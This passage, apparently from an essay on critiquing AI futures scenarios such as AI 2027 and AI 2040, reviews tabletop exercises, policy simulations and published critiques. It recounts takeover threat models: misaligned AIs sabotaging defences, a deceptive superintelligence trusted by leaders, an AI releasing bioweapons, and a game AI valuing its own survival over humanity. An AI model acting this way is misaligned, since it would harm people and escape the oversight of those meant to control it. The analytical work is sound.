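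Poudyal screened the scenarios before using them. Each could score up to two points on each of eight criteria, including the evidence behind it, its plausibility and its relevance to universities. To pass, a scenario needed at least 12 of the 16 points and no zeros. This pass mark applied only to the scenarios, not to the universities' policies, and it made little difference because every scenario in the final set scored 15 or 16.

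Poudyal fixed a set of 133 official documents and checked each scenario against each university's documents, 75 cases in all. The scoring covered six questions, including whether the documents recognise the situation, whether they give somebody the authority to decide, and whether an affected person has a procedure to follow. Good scores elsewhere couldn't make up for failing an essential question, because clear principles are of little use if nobody can apply them. A case passed if the rules gave a complete answer, or if they let a named person decide using stated criteria, with a right of review.

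| What the AI does | Complete answer | Named person decides by stated criteria | No adequate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assists a person | 2 | 14 | 9 |
| Carries out a delegated task | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| Acts with little supervision | 0 | 0 | 25 |

The universities' documents never directly contradicted one another, but in 50 of the 75 cases they named somebody in general terms, such as a lecturer or committee, without adequate criteria or procedures for a decision. All four successes with delegated tasks involved student assessment, where universities already have detailed rules. At least for universities, this supports the second reader's point about authority, that a policy can contain sensible principles and still fail once somebody in a story has to make a decision.

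The results cover only what is in the documents, and staff may have internal procedures or manage well without any. One researcher wrote the scenarios and scored every case, and nobody else checked the judgements. But the rules and records are explicit enough for someone else to repeat the exercise, which would be very hard with *AI 2040*.

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, automated much more of the test. They studied three harms from AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. For each harm, they had three short stories that GPT-4 had written in 2024, set in the United States about five years ahead. Members of the public had suggested remedies, such as requiring publishers to disclose their use of AI. The 31 remedies for political manipulation alone can be combined in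 just over two billion (2³¹) ways.

For each combination they tried, a language model rewrote the stories as if those remedies were in force. OpenAI's o3-mini then rated how severe the harm was and how many people it affected. The researchers had adjusted its instructions until its ratings resembled those of ordinary people, and on test stories its severity ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with theirs. They gave each combination a score:

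score = α × (reduction in harm) − β × (cost) + γ × (public support)

The research team estimated the costs, members of the public rated how much they wanted each remedy, and the weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts. A genetic algorithm searched for high-scoring combinations. It started with random ones, then repeatedly mixed parts of the better ones and made occasional random changes until it stopped finding improvements.

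| What the score counts | Average number of remedies chosen | Average fall in severity (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in harm only | 11 | 1.76 |
| Harm and public support equally | 7 | 1.73 |
| Harm and cost equally | 3 | 1.67 |
| Half harm, a quarter each for cost and support | 5 | 1.58 |
| All three equally | 1 | 1.28 |

Three well-chosen remedies reduced severity almost as much as eleven. When the score ignored cost, the algorithm often picked remedies the team considered illegal or technically impossible. One set of twelve remedies against sensationalism included four of these, such as a government ban on using AI to misrepresent facts.

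Barnett and colleagues stress that they measured perceived harm, and that their method should only help policymakers decide what to examine more closely. The people who rated an earlier set of stories agreed very little, so the model imitates an average of widely differing opinions. More seriously, the score does not penalise a story in which companies obey a rule they would profit from evading. The researchers discarded a combination if its story scored below 3 out of 5 for plausibility, but this happened less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

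The simulation can therefore compare many small policies, which the AI Futures Project's method handles badly, but it leaves out the equilibrium question. An official could use it to pick a few promising combinations of policies, then write a longer story for each while someone else plays the companies and looks for ways around the rules.

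## Testing how governments and companies would behave

A writer working alone has to decide what every rival, such as OpenBrain or Beijing, would do next, and can easily have one of them act foolishly when it suits the story. Critics can check for this with a tabletop exercise or a written critique. In a tabletop exercise, each player receives one actor's goals and spends a few hours pursuing them against the others. In a written critique, the critic asks whether an actor with those interests would really behave as a passage in the scenario describes. Exercises are better for finding moves that nobody had thought of, while critiques are better for showing which assumption is wrong.

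### How a tabletop exercise runs

The team behind *AI 2027* has run its exercise more than 30 times. Players have included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The original version begins in April 2027, just after the point in the story where China steals OpenBrain's AI. The designers chose this moment because it is the last in their scenario that feels to them at all like a robust prediction.

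In *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, the announcement of a 2026 session by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, play now starts in January 2028 with an AI that works like a remote employee. Players take the roles of the US government, a leading AI company's management and its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. A facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world and decides whether contested actions succeed, rolling dice when the outcome is uncertain. Each turn takes about 30 minutes and covers one to three months, so a session of three to four hours covers six months to two years.

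In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI in a game with about a dozen people. He rolled dice to determine its values and got an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity if it had to choose. He then planned for it as it grew more capable each round, and he points out that a real superintelligence would have made better plans. The AI is therefore probably too weak in the later rounds, unless the facilitator compensates by letting mediocre plans succeed.

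### What players discover

Players in a table-top exercise have to use a turn to negotiate a treaty that a scenario writer could conclude in one sentence, and the AI improves in the meantime. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report that international negotiations were too slow during the simulated crisis, and that governments knew only what the AI's developer chose to tell them. They suggest that governments use public funding and procurement as leverage to get more information.

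Facilitators who run the same game for many groups can also look for patterns. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues did this for Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI. Players kept trying to collect researchers, computing power and data. When somebody disrupted the chip supply, AI progress slowed but didn't stop, and the game's world became less stable.

Games also reveal consequences two or three steps away from a move. In one AI Futures Project game, conventional missiles destroyed much of the world's computing power. Taiwan's chip factories immediately became more important, because a month of their output was now larger relative to the computing power that remained. This is relevant to *AI 2040*, in which the two governments keep the peace by threatening to destroy each other's data centres.

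### Why the outcome is not a probability

One player took part in two of the project's games, which ended in opposite ways. In the first, the American government was unusually alarmed and competent and led an international agreement to pause AI, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the alarmed and competent government, the other players acted as they expected the real actors would, and the AIs won easily. China had fewer chips and less influence abroad, and it had nothing to offer the leader in AI, which didn't want to stop. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, though it had little time because the game started only about nine months before superintelligence. The result therefore depended on which government was sensible, when the game started and how boldly one person played.

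The dice cause a similar problem, because the organisers set the odds and these affect how often the AI takes over. If the dice give the AI dangerous aims in half of all games, and it takes over in 80 per cent of those, takeover happens in 40 per cent of games. If the organisers had set the chance of dangerous aims at one in ten, the same play would lead to takeover in 8 per cent of games.

The choice of roles and subject also determines much of what players find. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma et al., 2026), from RAND, draws lessons from 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026. In nearly all of them, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers too fast for existing safety nets to cope. But these games were about an economic crisis and its effects on business and civil society. The agreement shows that people from government, business and civil society take the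 problem seriously when a game confronts them with it, but it can't show how likely the crisis is.

Playing more games would reduce the role of luck, but every game would still share the same assumptions. Language models could play thousands of them, and could also write the scenario branches and judge the results. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that nobody should use such games to inform policy without an auditable safety case, meaning a documented argument that this use is safe. One danger is that the model's words determine both what an actor attempts and what then happens in the simulated world. A model that tends to describe crises as escalating could produce a war that no player's decision had made likely. For now, Matlin would use the games to look for failures in AI systems that influence decisions.

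Human games can mislead in a simpler way, when people treat the scenario being played as evidence of the threat it depicts. AI companies have reportedly been rehearsing "the day after" a major AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) objects that news coverage treats such a scenario, and the worry of serious people, as evidence of the threat. A company can sensibly rehearse for something it considers unlikely. A game is useful to a critic when it reveals a particular move or a gap in the story, which can then be written down and argued about like any other objection.

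### Whether everyone else's defences stand still

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, criticized the passage in which an AI called Consensus-1 kills humanity. He examined whether the AI's plan would work, leaving aside the disputes over dates and over whether superintelligence is dangerous by default. In the scenario, Consensus-1 spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. They spread quietly until it triggers them, and drones kill most of the survivors.

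Buterin objected that the leading AI in this scenario acquires almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. Yet an infographic in the scenario shows cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can turn fields into factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with air filters, germ-killing lamps and sensors that detect unfamiliar viruses.

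Buterin estimated roughly how much technologies already under development could cut the spread of a disease. Better air quality might cut it fourfold, telling infected people immediately threefold, and a crude boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, which together make a factor of 18. He gave a range of 10 to 20 and wrote that this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. For measles, that holds only near the top of his range, because one case infects roughly 12 to 18 people in a population without immunity. After a tenfold cut, each case would still infect more than one other person. But he expected far better defences than these in a world with superintelligence.

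The defences would fail if Consensus-1 controlled the authorities running them, hacked all the defences at once, or persuaded people that they didn't need any. Buterin thought that people are too quick to assume they can't resist hacking and persuasion. If AI tools for finding software flaws are openly available, developers can remove the flaws before releasing a program. People facing a superhuman persuader could use their own, only slightly less capable AI to analyse what the persuader tells them. He suggested that even a good chance of an attack partly failing might be enough to deter an AI that already held a powerful position.

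Kokotajlo (2025) replied point by point the next day in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, writing, "I don't see the contradiction." He imagines that during 2028 the leading companies and their AIs absorb, partner with or crush their competitors. In his scenario, the marvellous technologies do appear, but misaligned AIs develop nearly all of them and sabotage any defence that would get in their way. Humanity has no slightly weaker AI on its side. The Chinese company raced as hard as OpenBrain did, so its AI is misaligned too, and American leaders wouldn't trust it anyway.

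This answers the charge of inconsistency, but Kokotajlo acknowledged that the race ending doesn't really discuss such a merger. Buterin had therefore found an unstated assumption that the story depends on, which is that power becomes so concentrated that nobody independent can build defences. Kokotajlo also conceded that real events would probably be messier than the passage, and that later arrival dates would leave more room for defence. He still thought that humanity's position would be grim once a company and its government trusted a deceptive superintelligence.

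The discussion below his reply went further into how OpenBrain's staff would behave. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, suggested that employees who feared for their lives could ask human experts for the 50 best defensive projects and compare the list with the AI's. A great idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious. Kokotajlo replied that the public is in a similar position towards OpenAI today. Outsiders could list reforms that would limit the company's power and find that it wasn't carrying out the best ones, but they couldn't agree on whether this was sinister. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, pointed out that a company's whole staff has far more power over its AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted this and said he had been imagining leaders who trusted the AI and a few suspicious juniors. The disagreement had begun over whether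 air filters work and had narrowed to whether OpenBrain's managers would believe a warning.

### How the two governments would settle a dispute

In the 2031 chapter of *AI 2040*, the two presidents yell at each other about continual learning, which would let an AI pick up new skills on the job. This would be very profitable but would undermine safety checks that study a model before its release. *AI 2040* generalises from the scene that nations will prohibit whatever a majority of them, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe.

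In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn calls this half a deal. The plan explains in detail how each government can monitor the other and destroy its computing power, but it has no procedure for settling disputes before either side resorts to that. Agreements are normally meant to narrow what the parties can fight over. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for example, is supposed to allow outcomes different from those the balance of power alone would produce. 1a3orn doubts that the omission is an accident, because a procedure that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

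Kokotajlo replied for the AI Futures Project that the team had debated how much structure to impose and thought it had chosen well. He said he would gladly add a better governance arrangement to the plan if anyone had one. He also argued that transparency and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present even if governments had to improvise in each dispute.

That second argument compares life under the deal with life without it, whereas 1a3orn was asking whether anyone would sign. A leader in Beijing would be trading a diffuse risk from AI for a definite one, since a rival could now cripple the country's economy at will. In a rejoinder, 1a3orn suggested that this power might be used for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China might trigger the destruction on purpose if its economy depended less on chips than America's, or an unstable American president might trigger it on a whim. Radar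 stations can detect a nuclear launch, and each side knows that the other has them, but the equivalent warning for AI would come from a panel of experts known for disagreeing.

A second objection was that China may not want the deal. The authors expect it to accept because it would otherwise fall fatally behind. 1a3orn put the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and listed many industries in which China leads, including batteries, industrial robots and power plants. A confident country might not believe that being eight months behind could ruin it, even if it could. Kokotajlo conceded that the argument that China would want a deal would be much weaker if China caught up or didn't recognise the danger. He added that America would then have more reason to want one, because the side that is falling behind always does.

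But both sides have to agree to a deal, and in the game with the alarmed China, the weaker side badly wanted a pause and couldn't get one. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* describes this difficulty as a missing bargaining range, meaning there are no terms both sides would accept. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved America's advantage would look to Beijing like containment. Better inspections can't fix this, because the two sides disagree about who should gain as well as about who might cheat.

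1a3orn's last objection was that governments would have physical access to almost everything people did with AI. The plan includes a promise not to store users' data, but it limits the strictest version to computing power equal to 100,000 high-end chips, and allows up to 100 billion with no such promise. Kokotajlo answered that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except an indefinite halt, and that the plan would still work with much more private use. Another commenter asked why governments strong enough to carry out Plan A wouldn't choose the version without privacy, which would give them more power. This is the equilibrium question again, and Kokotajlo's offer of a more private plan doesn't answer it, because the plan would still need somebody who could make the governments keep the promise.

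### The chips that a broken deal would leave behind

In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Davidson objects to a central feature of the plan, which is that from about 2030 the deal holds back improvements in AI software while the number of chips keeps growing. He compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with wooden buildings. If the deal collapsed, companies could improve AI using all those chips and a stock of published algorithms that regulators had banned.

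By 2033 the world would have about 100 times as much computing power as at the start of the deal, and by 2040 about 10,000 times as much. Davidson takes from the authors' own work that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. Two tenfold increases make it 5² = 25 times faster, and four make it 5⁴ = 625 times faster. Larsen's range for a tenfold change is 3.5 to 8. An explosion that would have taken a year at the start of the deal would then take this long:

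| Speed-up from each tenfold increase | If the deal breaks in 2033 | If the deal breaks in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 8 | 6 days | 2 hours |

The 2040 column extrapolates from an estimate for one tenfold change to four. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some steps take time however many chips there are. If an experiment needs a week to produce a result, more computing power won't produce it sooner. If a tenth of the year's work cannot be sped up, that work still takes 36.5 days, so the explosion takes 37 days even if everything else goes 625 times faster. In 2033, with everything else going 25 times faster, it takes 50 days. That would still be alarmingly fast, but governments would have weeks to respond instead of hours.

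They need that time because the deal relies on each country threatening to destroy the other's data centres if the other cheats. The chips in those data centres also stop working unless the rival country keeps sending encrypted permission. Davidson worries that detecting the cheating or destroying the data centres could take days, which might give the cheating country enough time to finish, or to smuggle out its AI and algorithms.

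He worries most about whether a government would carry out the threat. If America cheats and China destroys the American data centres, China loses its own in return, whereas if China joins the race, both countries keep theirs. Mutual destruction would also leave China weaker relative to America. In the plan's figures for 2040, America has 35 per cent of the world's computing power and China has 20 per cent. Each country also keeps some chips in storage, beyond the other's reach, and America has 80 per cent of those and China 8 per cent. If only the stored chips survived, China's computing power would fall from a little over half of America's to a tenth. To prevent rapid rebuilding, both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the physical economy.

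In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops a country from attacking. Here the attack is the punishment, so the same fear discourages a government from punishing a cheat. China would have to stay convinced, even as its leaders changed, that an uncontrolled AI was worse than ruin. Davidson suggests fixing this by programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres without asking a human. This would make the threat more credible, but it would give AI a decision that most people would want humans to make.

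He would rather start by limiting chips and letting software improve slowly. A government that did this could build more data centres if it later changed its mind, whereas one that had already built them would have to demolish them. But the approach has drawbacks. Large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than smaller ones that reason in ways people can't read, and software, unlike data centres, can leak to secret projects. Forethought readers added that a new method of learning could arrive without warning, and that governments would again have to agree on which research to allow. So a plan designed to avoid Davidson's problem could run into 1a3orn's more often.

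Larsen responded by proposing a variant of Plan A that restricts mainly computing power instead of algorithms, which he thinks would also be easier to enforce. This is a good response because it changes the part of the plan that Davidson criticised. Nobody can tell whether the variant is better until its authors work out how safety research would proceed with fewer chips and what would happen when a better algorithm appears. Davidson isn't sure himself, and is sympathetic to Plan A overall. He adds that his objection matters less to someone who thinks AI would almost certainly kill everyone without a deal. If the risk without a deal is only 10 per cent, a plan that makes its own collapse more dangerous could do more harm than good.

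### Whether there has to be a race

Ngo disputes the reason for having the deal at all. He objects to parts of the scenario that present racing as the default, including the statement that "neither side trusts the other to honor Plan A", the main chart of options, and the insistence on full verification. He expects AI to cause serious political trouble inside both countries well before superintelligence, and expects that trouble to make their leaders cautious.

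Ngo predicts a conflict between the parties in the United States, where Republicans remember a decade of what they regard as censorship on social media and Democrats fear the power of technology entrepreneurs. In China, he predicts a conflict between the Communist Party and the population, since AI could help the party with surveillance but also help people express discontent. He sees no strong case that fear of a foreign rival would outweigh these worries. Even at the height of the Cold War, civil rights and the Vietnam War caused upheaval in American politics, and the country raced hardest in its space programme, which was fairly isolated.

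He also thinks that assuming a race can help cause one, though he doesn't claim that a race is impossible. If safety researchers keep describing the United States and China as racing, restraint starts to look naive. He compares this reasoning to that of the mathematician John von Neumann, who is said to have favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. In Ngo's account, von Neumann reasoned from an abstract game in which war was the logical outcome, and overlooked the many ordinary frictions that kept the two powers from fighting. Ngo argues that domestic regulation should come before a treaty, because a treaty that rests on existing laws would be sturdier, and because leaders could use a deal imposed from above to consolidate power at home.

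Larsen lists a "Domestic-first Plan A" among the alternatives he would most like someone to write up, and says it resembles what Ngo has in mind. Under this plan, America would regulate its own companies strictly enough to reduce the risk of an AI takeover to an acceptable level, which would require a long slowdown. Other countries might do the same, and if they didn't, America would move on to the deal. Larsen says American governance is outside his team's expertise and they are especially uncertain about it.

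The authors were later willing to start with regulation at home, which concedes Ngo's point about the order of events. They haven't answered his point about causes, because they still keep the deal as a fallback in case China races. Ngo hasn't shown that the assumption does harm, either. The von Neumann story is a single case, and the attack he is said to have wanted never happened. A tabletop exercise could provide some evidence. Organisers could give half the groups a briefing that describes a race and the other half the same facts without the word "race", then compare how often the players choose to slow down. This would show whether the description alone can change how people play, though it wouldn't predict what presidents will do.

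### What kind of answer each critique needs

Some of these objections concern whether parts of the scenario are consistent with each other, so they hold even if the reader accepts everything the authors believe about AI and politics. Others are disagreements about how the world works.

| Critique | What it attacks | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Buterin | Internal logic: only one side benefits from new technology | An account of how independent rivals disappear before they can build defences |
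| 1a3orn on disputes | Internal logic: nothing comes between shouting and destruction | A draft procedure, and the 2031 dispute replayed under it |
| 1a3orn on China | Premise: China will expect to fall fatally behind | Evidence of how Chinese leaders see the gap |
| Davidson | Internal logic: the plan makes its own collapse more dangerous | A redesigned plan, or good reason to believe the threat |
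| Ngo | Premise: the two countries will race unless a deal stops them | Evidence about what leaders fear most, and a story that begins without a race |

Authors can often fix a problem of internal logic themselves, but the fix tends to add a new assumption. Kokotajlo fixed the ending of *AI 2027* by adding a wave of mergers in 2028, and a critic can now ask whether competition authorities, investors or rival governments would allow them. Anyone who defends mutual destruction against Davidson has to assume that several successive leaders in both countries will keep fearing AI more than economic ruin.

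Kokotajlo usually challenges critics to write something better. He asked Buterin for a page on defensive technologies that people could start building now, a page on where events diverge from *AI 2027*, and one to three pages on what follows until about 2035. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who builds the tools against persuasion, since nobody can build them before 2028 and OpenBrain's AI may be undermining them by then. The challenge is fair to Buterin and Ngo, who believe the world would go differently and should be able to describe how. It is less fair to 1a3orn, because a person can notice that a scenario is missing something without being able to supply it.

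## Writing a rival scenario or a set of scenarios

Writing a rival scenario tests whether a critic's own assumptions fit together. A list of objections can't do this, so a critic can be right about every flaw in a scenario and still have no coherent picture of the future. For example, someone might object to *AI 2027* on the grounds that governments would step in long before AI took over AI research, and that AI would have had little effect on ordinary life by then. Either objection could be true, but governments seldom act against a danger that voters can't see, so a critic who put both in one story would need something else to alarm politicians.

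Writing a rival scenario also puts the critic's own predictions on record. When Kokotajlo and colleagues invited readers to counter *AI 2027*, they argued that concrete predictions and public disagreement would let people judge years later who had been right. A good rival shows that the same starting facts allow another ending, though it doesn't refute the original, because two incompatible scenarios can both be coherent. Readers can then look for the point where the two diverge.

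### Rewrites and rival forecasts

In the simplest kind of rival scenario, the critic goes through the original chapter by chapter, keeping what seems right and rewriting the rest. Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, replied to *AI 2027* section by section in 2025. Readers can see each disagreement beside the passage it concerns. But the critic also accepts the original's choice of subject, so a section-by-section reply to *AI 2027* will mostly be about an American company and its Chinese competitor, even if the critic thinks something else will matter more.

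A critic can also keep the story up to one point and write a new continuation from there. David Abecassis, who contributed ideas to *AI 2027* early on, wrote an alternate branch, which the AI Futures Project links to from its website. A branch like this can show whether the scenario's outcome depended on a particular decision.

A rival forecast starts again from today's facts. The AI Futures Project offers its $2,500 prize for this kind of work and lists three examples that would meet its standard: *AI and Leviathan*, *A History of The Future* and *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*. All three are older than the prize, so an entry evidently has to be good but needn't answer *AI 2027* point by point. The prize announcement lists no winners, but the project has published other people's work on its blog, including Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* in January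 2026. *AI 2027* has less room for that question because one company dominates its American side.

Betting takes much less effort than writing a forecast. One critic bet the project $100 that AI would not reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. But Kokotajlo and colleagues soon worried that most of the bets people offered depended on whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028. Two people can agree about that and still disagree about who will control the AI or how governments will react, and they would need to write scenarios to discover those disagreements.

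### Plans that nobody has written out

A rival plan answers a prescriptive scenario such as *AI 2040*. Larsen called for rivals in the same form. He argued that most published plans for AI are abstract enough to suit many possible futures, so nobody has had to face their trade-offs in any particular one, and contradictions can stay hidden. The table lists four plans he especially wanted somebody to write up and, in the last column, one question the writer of each plan would have to settle.

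| Plan | What governments do | What the story would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite halt | Stop all frontier development for at least a few years | Who decides that it is safe to resume? |
| Domestic-first | America regulates its own companies, and seeks a deal later if other countries don't follow | What does America do if China catches up during the slowdown? |
| Chip arms control | Countries limit how many AI chips they own or add | What happens when better algorithms get more out of the same chips? |
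| "CERN for AI" | One international project builds frontier AI, and regulators keep everyone else well behind | Who controls the project's AI if its members fall out? |

Versions of the halt differ in what would end it. Governments might wait for progress in alignment, for working lie detectors, or even for enhanced human intelligence or human minds uploaded to computers. These could take very different lengths of time, so a scenario about one version would be a poor test of the others.

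The name "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, also covers more than one plan. In the Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness*, it is a jointly governed institution that would train Europe's own models and do safety research with partners such as Britain and Japan. This institution could add another competitor to the race, whereas Larsen's version replaces the race with a single project. People could support a "CERN for AI" for years without noticing the difference, but anyone writing a scenario would have to choose a version early on.

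Larsen also wants scenarios for plans that he considers worse than Plan A but easier to carry out. These may be the most useful, since Plan A says that governments probably won't adopt it.

### Tool AI and d/acc

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, published two scenarios that fall between a forecast and a plan. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote them after interviewing experts, who then commented on the drafts. In "Tool AI", people get many of the benefits they expect from AGI by using powerful systems that assist them but have little ability to act on their own. In "d/acc", short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration, many separate groups develop technology, with an emphasis on defence. Vitalik Buterin contributed to the second scenario, which covers some of what Kokotajlo had challenged him to write about.

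Both stories run to 2035, and the Foresight Institute presents them as starting points for criticism, not as predictions or endorsements. Each is meant to be plausible under certain conditions, so a critic should ask whether those conditions could last. The equilibrium test from the AI Futures Project's essay reveals an obvious problem with Tool AI. If AI agents are profitable, a company that builds only tools gives up profit to its competitors, so the writer has to explain who or what stops companies from building agents.

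The writers reported that nearly every expert they interviewed preferred the Tool AI future, at least for the near term. A reader was surprised, because only one of 39 respondents to the reader's own survey on the Effective Altruism Forum had voted to ban AI agents. Someone from the project replied that the experts had mostly seen Tool AI as an interim solution that would let society prepare and build AGI later. This resolves the apparent conflict but creates a gap in the story, because somebody has to decide when the interim ends, just as somebody has to end Larsen's halt.

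The same reader objected to d/acc on practical grounds, arguing that batteries are too expensive to store several days of electricity, that growing food in containers under artificial light is inefficient, and that most scientists would rather specialise than combine several kinds of career. None of these details matters much by itself, but the scenario depends on defensive technology being cheap enough for ordinary communities to buy. That assumption would be doubtful if most of the scenario's examples turned out to be too expensive.

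To get the stories examined in more detail, the Foresight Institute and the forecasting site Metaculus wrote questions about the milestones in each. A $5,000 prize, shared among the eight best contributors, rewarded comments rather than forecasts. According to *AI Pathways*, the project's website, the competition ended in November 2025 and people can submit forecasts until 2030. This is a sensible way to attach probabilities to a story, because the writers can follow one path without interruption while other people estimate the probability of each step.

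### Rivals that argue instead of telling a story

Some of the best-known alternatives to *AI 2027* contain no story. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, and argued that AI would take decades to transform the economy because people and organisations adapt slowly. The AI Futures Project replied with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* and later published a piece on the common ground between the two views.

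In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept some of *AI 2027*'s assumptions. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving fast. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence would follow. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its weaker performance on open-ended ones. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient.

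A good argument against expecting the writers to produce a scenario is that their main claim covers a great many futures. Organisations could adapt slowly whether or not China steals an American model, and a detailed story would commit the writers to events they don't mean to predict. It would also give them credibility they hadn't earned, because readers tend to overestimate how likely detailed stories are.

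One part of their view does need a story, though. If AI automates AI research and superintelligence doesn't follow, something must be holding it back, which could be a shortage of chips, the time experiments take, or research problems whose answers nobody can easily check. A two-page account of one company's first year after automation would show which of these they are relying on and whether it would last. Because they also recommend policies, they should be willing to describe one attack or accident in which a more resilient society does better, including who paid for the preparations. This would be far shorter than a 90-page scenario, and it would let readers compare this view with *AI 2027* where the two differ most.

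### Combining uncertainties

To build an exploratory set of scenarios, writers choose a few important uncertainties, combine the possible outcomes of each, and keep the combinations worth planning for. Planners call this morphological analysis.

Suppose a team chooses three parameters and gives each three values:

- AI progress until 2035 is slow, steady or fast.
- The best systems come from many developers who let anyone download them, from a few companies, or from government projects.
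- The United States and China have an agreement, an ordinary rivalry or an arms race.

There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. The team rules out four pairs of values because it judges that slow progress wouldn't justify an arms race or government projects, that governments in an arms race wouldn't let anyone download the best systems, and that fast progress would be too expensive for all but a few developers.

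Each pair appears in three of the 27 futures, because the remaining parameter can take any value. That makes 12, but three futures contain two forbidden pairs each, so the team discards nine and keeps these 18:

| Who builds the best systems | Slow progress | Steady progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many developers | Agreement, rivalry | Agreement, rivalry | None |
| A few companies | Agreement, rivalry | Agreement, rivalry, arms race | Agreement, rivalry, arms race |
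| Government projects | None | Agreement, rivalry, arms race | Agreement, rivalry, arms race |

Every rule here is a prediction, and a wrong one can exclude a future that matters. If the team is wrong about the cost of fast progress, two of the excluded futures become possible again. In both, anyone can download an extraordinarily capable AI, which might make them the most dangerous in the set.

The team still has to choose a few futures to write about. Three are enough to include every value once:

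- slow progress, many developers and rivalry
- steady progress, a few companies and agreement
- fast progress, government projects and an arms race

In these three futures, fast progress appears only with an arms race. If a policy fails in that future, nobody can tell whether speed or rivalry caused the failure. Adding a fourth future with fast progress, a few companies and an agreement would help to separate the two.

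### How the Centre for Future Generations built its set

The Centre for Future Generations used this method between August 2024 and April 2025 to produce its five scenarios. Its staff began with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI, such as where to invest billions or what to put in an international agreement. They cut these to nine by removing parameters that mainly acted through others or depended on them. For example, a public backlash matters largely because it makes an international agreement more likely, and job losses depend largely on what AI can do. Removing such parameters saves work, because two parameters that nearly always move together produce many unnecessary combinations.

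Each of the nine became a yes-or-no question with a definition. For instance, a powerful open-weight model is one that was trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations and whose weights anyone can download. Definitions like this make the combinations easier to check, but they create sharp cutoffs, so a developer with a 12-month lead counts as a clear front-runner while one with an 11-month lead doesn't.

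To narrow down the 512 combinations, the staff looked for pairs and triplets of answers that were inconsistent, implausible or of little use to policymakers, and explained four of their decisions:

| What the staff discarded | Their reason |
|---|---|
| An escalating race between the United States and China, without automated AI research | Governments wouldn't treat AI as so urgent |
| No automated AI research and no reliable way to align very capable AI | Alignment matters less if AI remains limited |
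| A clear front-runner and a narrow American lead over China, without an international agreement | Both can't be true while companies lead development |
| Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | Plausible, but less useful for policy |

Under these rules, automated research, alignment and the race can combine in five ways instead of eight. The three parameters in the third row can combine in seven ways, and open-weight models and safeguards in three. The ninth parameter, whether AI agents are economically useful, is unrestricted and can take either of its two values. That leaves 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210 combinations. The staff reduced these to about ten stories by grouping similar futures and deciding which ones policymakers most needed to see, so far more of the narrowing came from judgement than from logic.

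Two of the published rules also contain mistakes. The table of parameters defines a narrow American lead as less than a year, but the explanation of the third rule says at least a year, a definition that would be consistent with an American front-runner. For the fourth rule, the staff say they want to keep the futures with misuse, but their formula removes the futures in which safeguards fail. The finished scenarios include misuse of an open-weight model, so the error is probably only in the write-up. Outsiders can find such mistakes because the Centre published its rules, which few scenario writers do.

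The first rule is harder to defend. Governments could start an expensive race because they expect automated research, even if it never arrives. The Centre's own definition of a race requires large national projects but doesn't require them to succeed. A decade of tension over a technology that disappoints is plausible, and European officials might handle it badly if they had prepared only for a race that produces results.

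Twenty outside experts reviewed the drafts. The Centre invited people from academia, civil society and government but excluded anyone directly affiliated with industry. The staff had assumed that an arms race would lead to war, but some reviewers thought a long, tense standoff was also possible, so the finished scenario has both endings. The staff themselves added a new ending to the fastest scenario after Chinese companies such as DeepSeek released strong open-weight models.

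The set isn't fully independent of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the 20 experts, the Centre used *AI 2027*'s estimates of computing power as an upper limit for most of its own, and its staff exchanged drafts with other writers in an informal group, the AI Scenarios Network. Any agreement between the two projects is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent projects would be.

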